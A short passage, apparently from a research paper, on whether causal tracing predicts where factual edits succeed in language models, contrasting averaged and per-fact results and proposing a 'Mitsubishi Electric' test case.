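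Results for individual facts weaken the case for using edits to confirm a trace. Meng and colleagues found that, on average, edits worked best at the layers and token that causal tracing identified. When Hase and colleagues compared individual facts, the match for layers largely disappeared. The evidence for token position still consists mainly of averages, and Hase and colleagues say that a comparison across individual facts would be stronger. Among the diffusion models, DiffuGPT-m is an exception, with its strongest trace at the first subject token and its most successful edits at the last.

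In left-to-right models, names like "Mitsubishi Electric" would be a good test of whether tracing predicts where an edit will work for an individual fact. The trace for this company's headquarters peaked at "Mitsubishi", so if tracing does predict this, changing the model's answer should be easier at "Mitsubishi" than at "Electric". But an edit at "Mitsubishi" could also change the headquarters the model gives for other companies whose names begin with that word, so "Electric" might still be the better place to edit even if the model had recalled Tokyo at "Mitsubishi".
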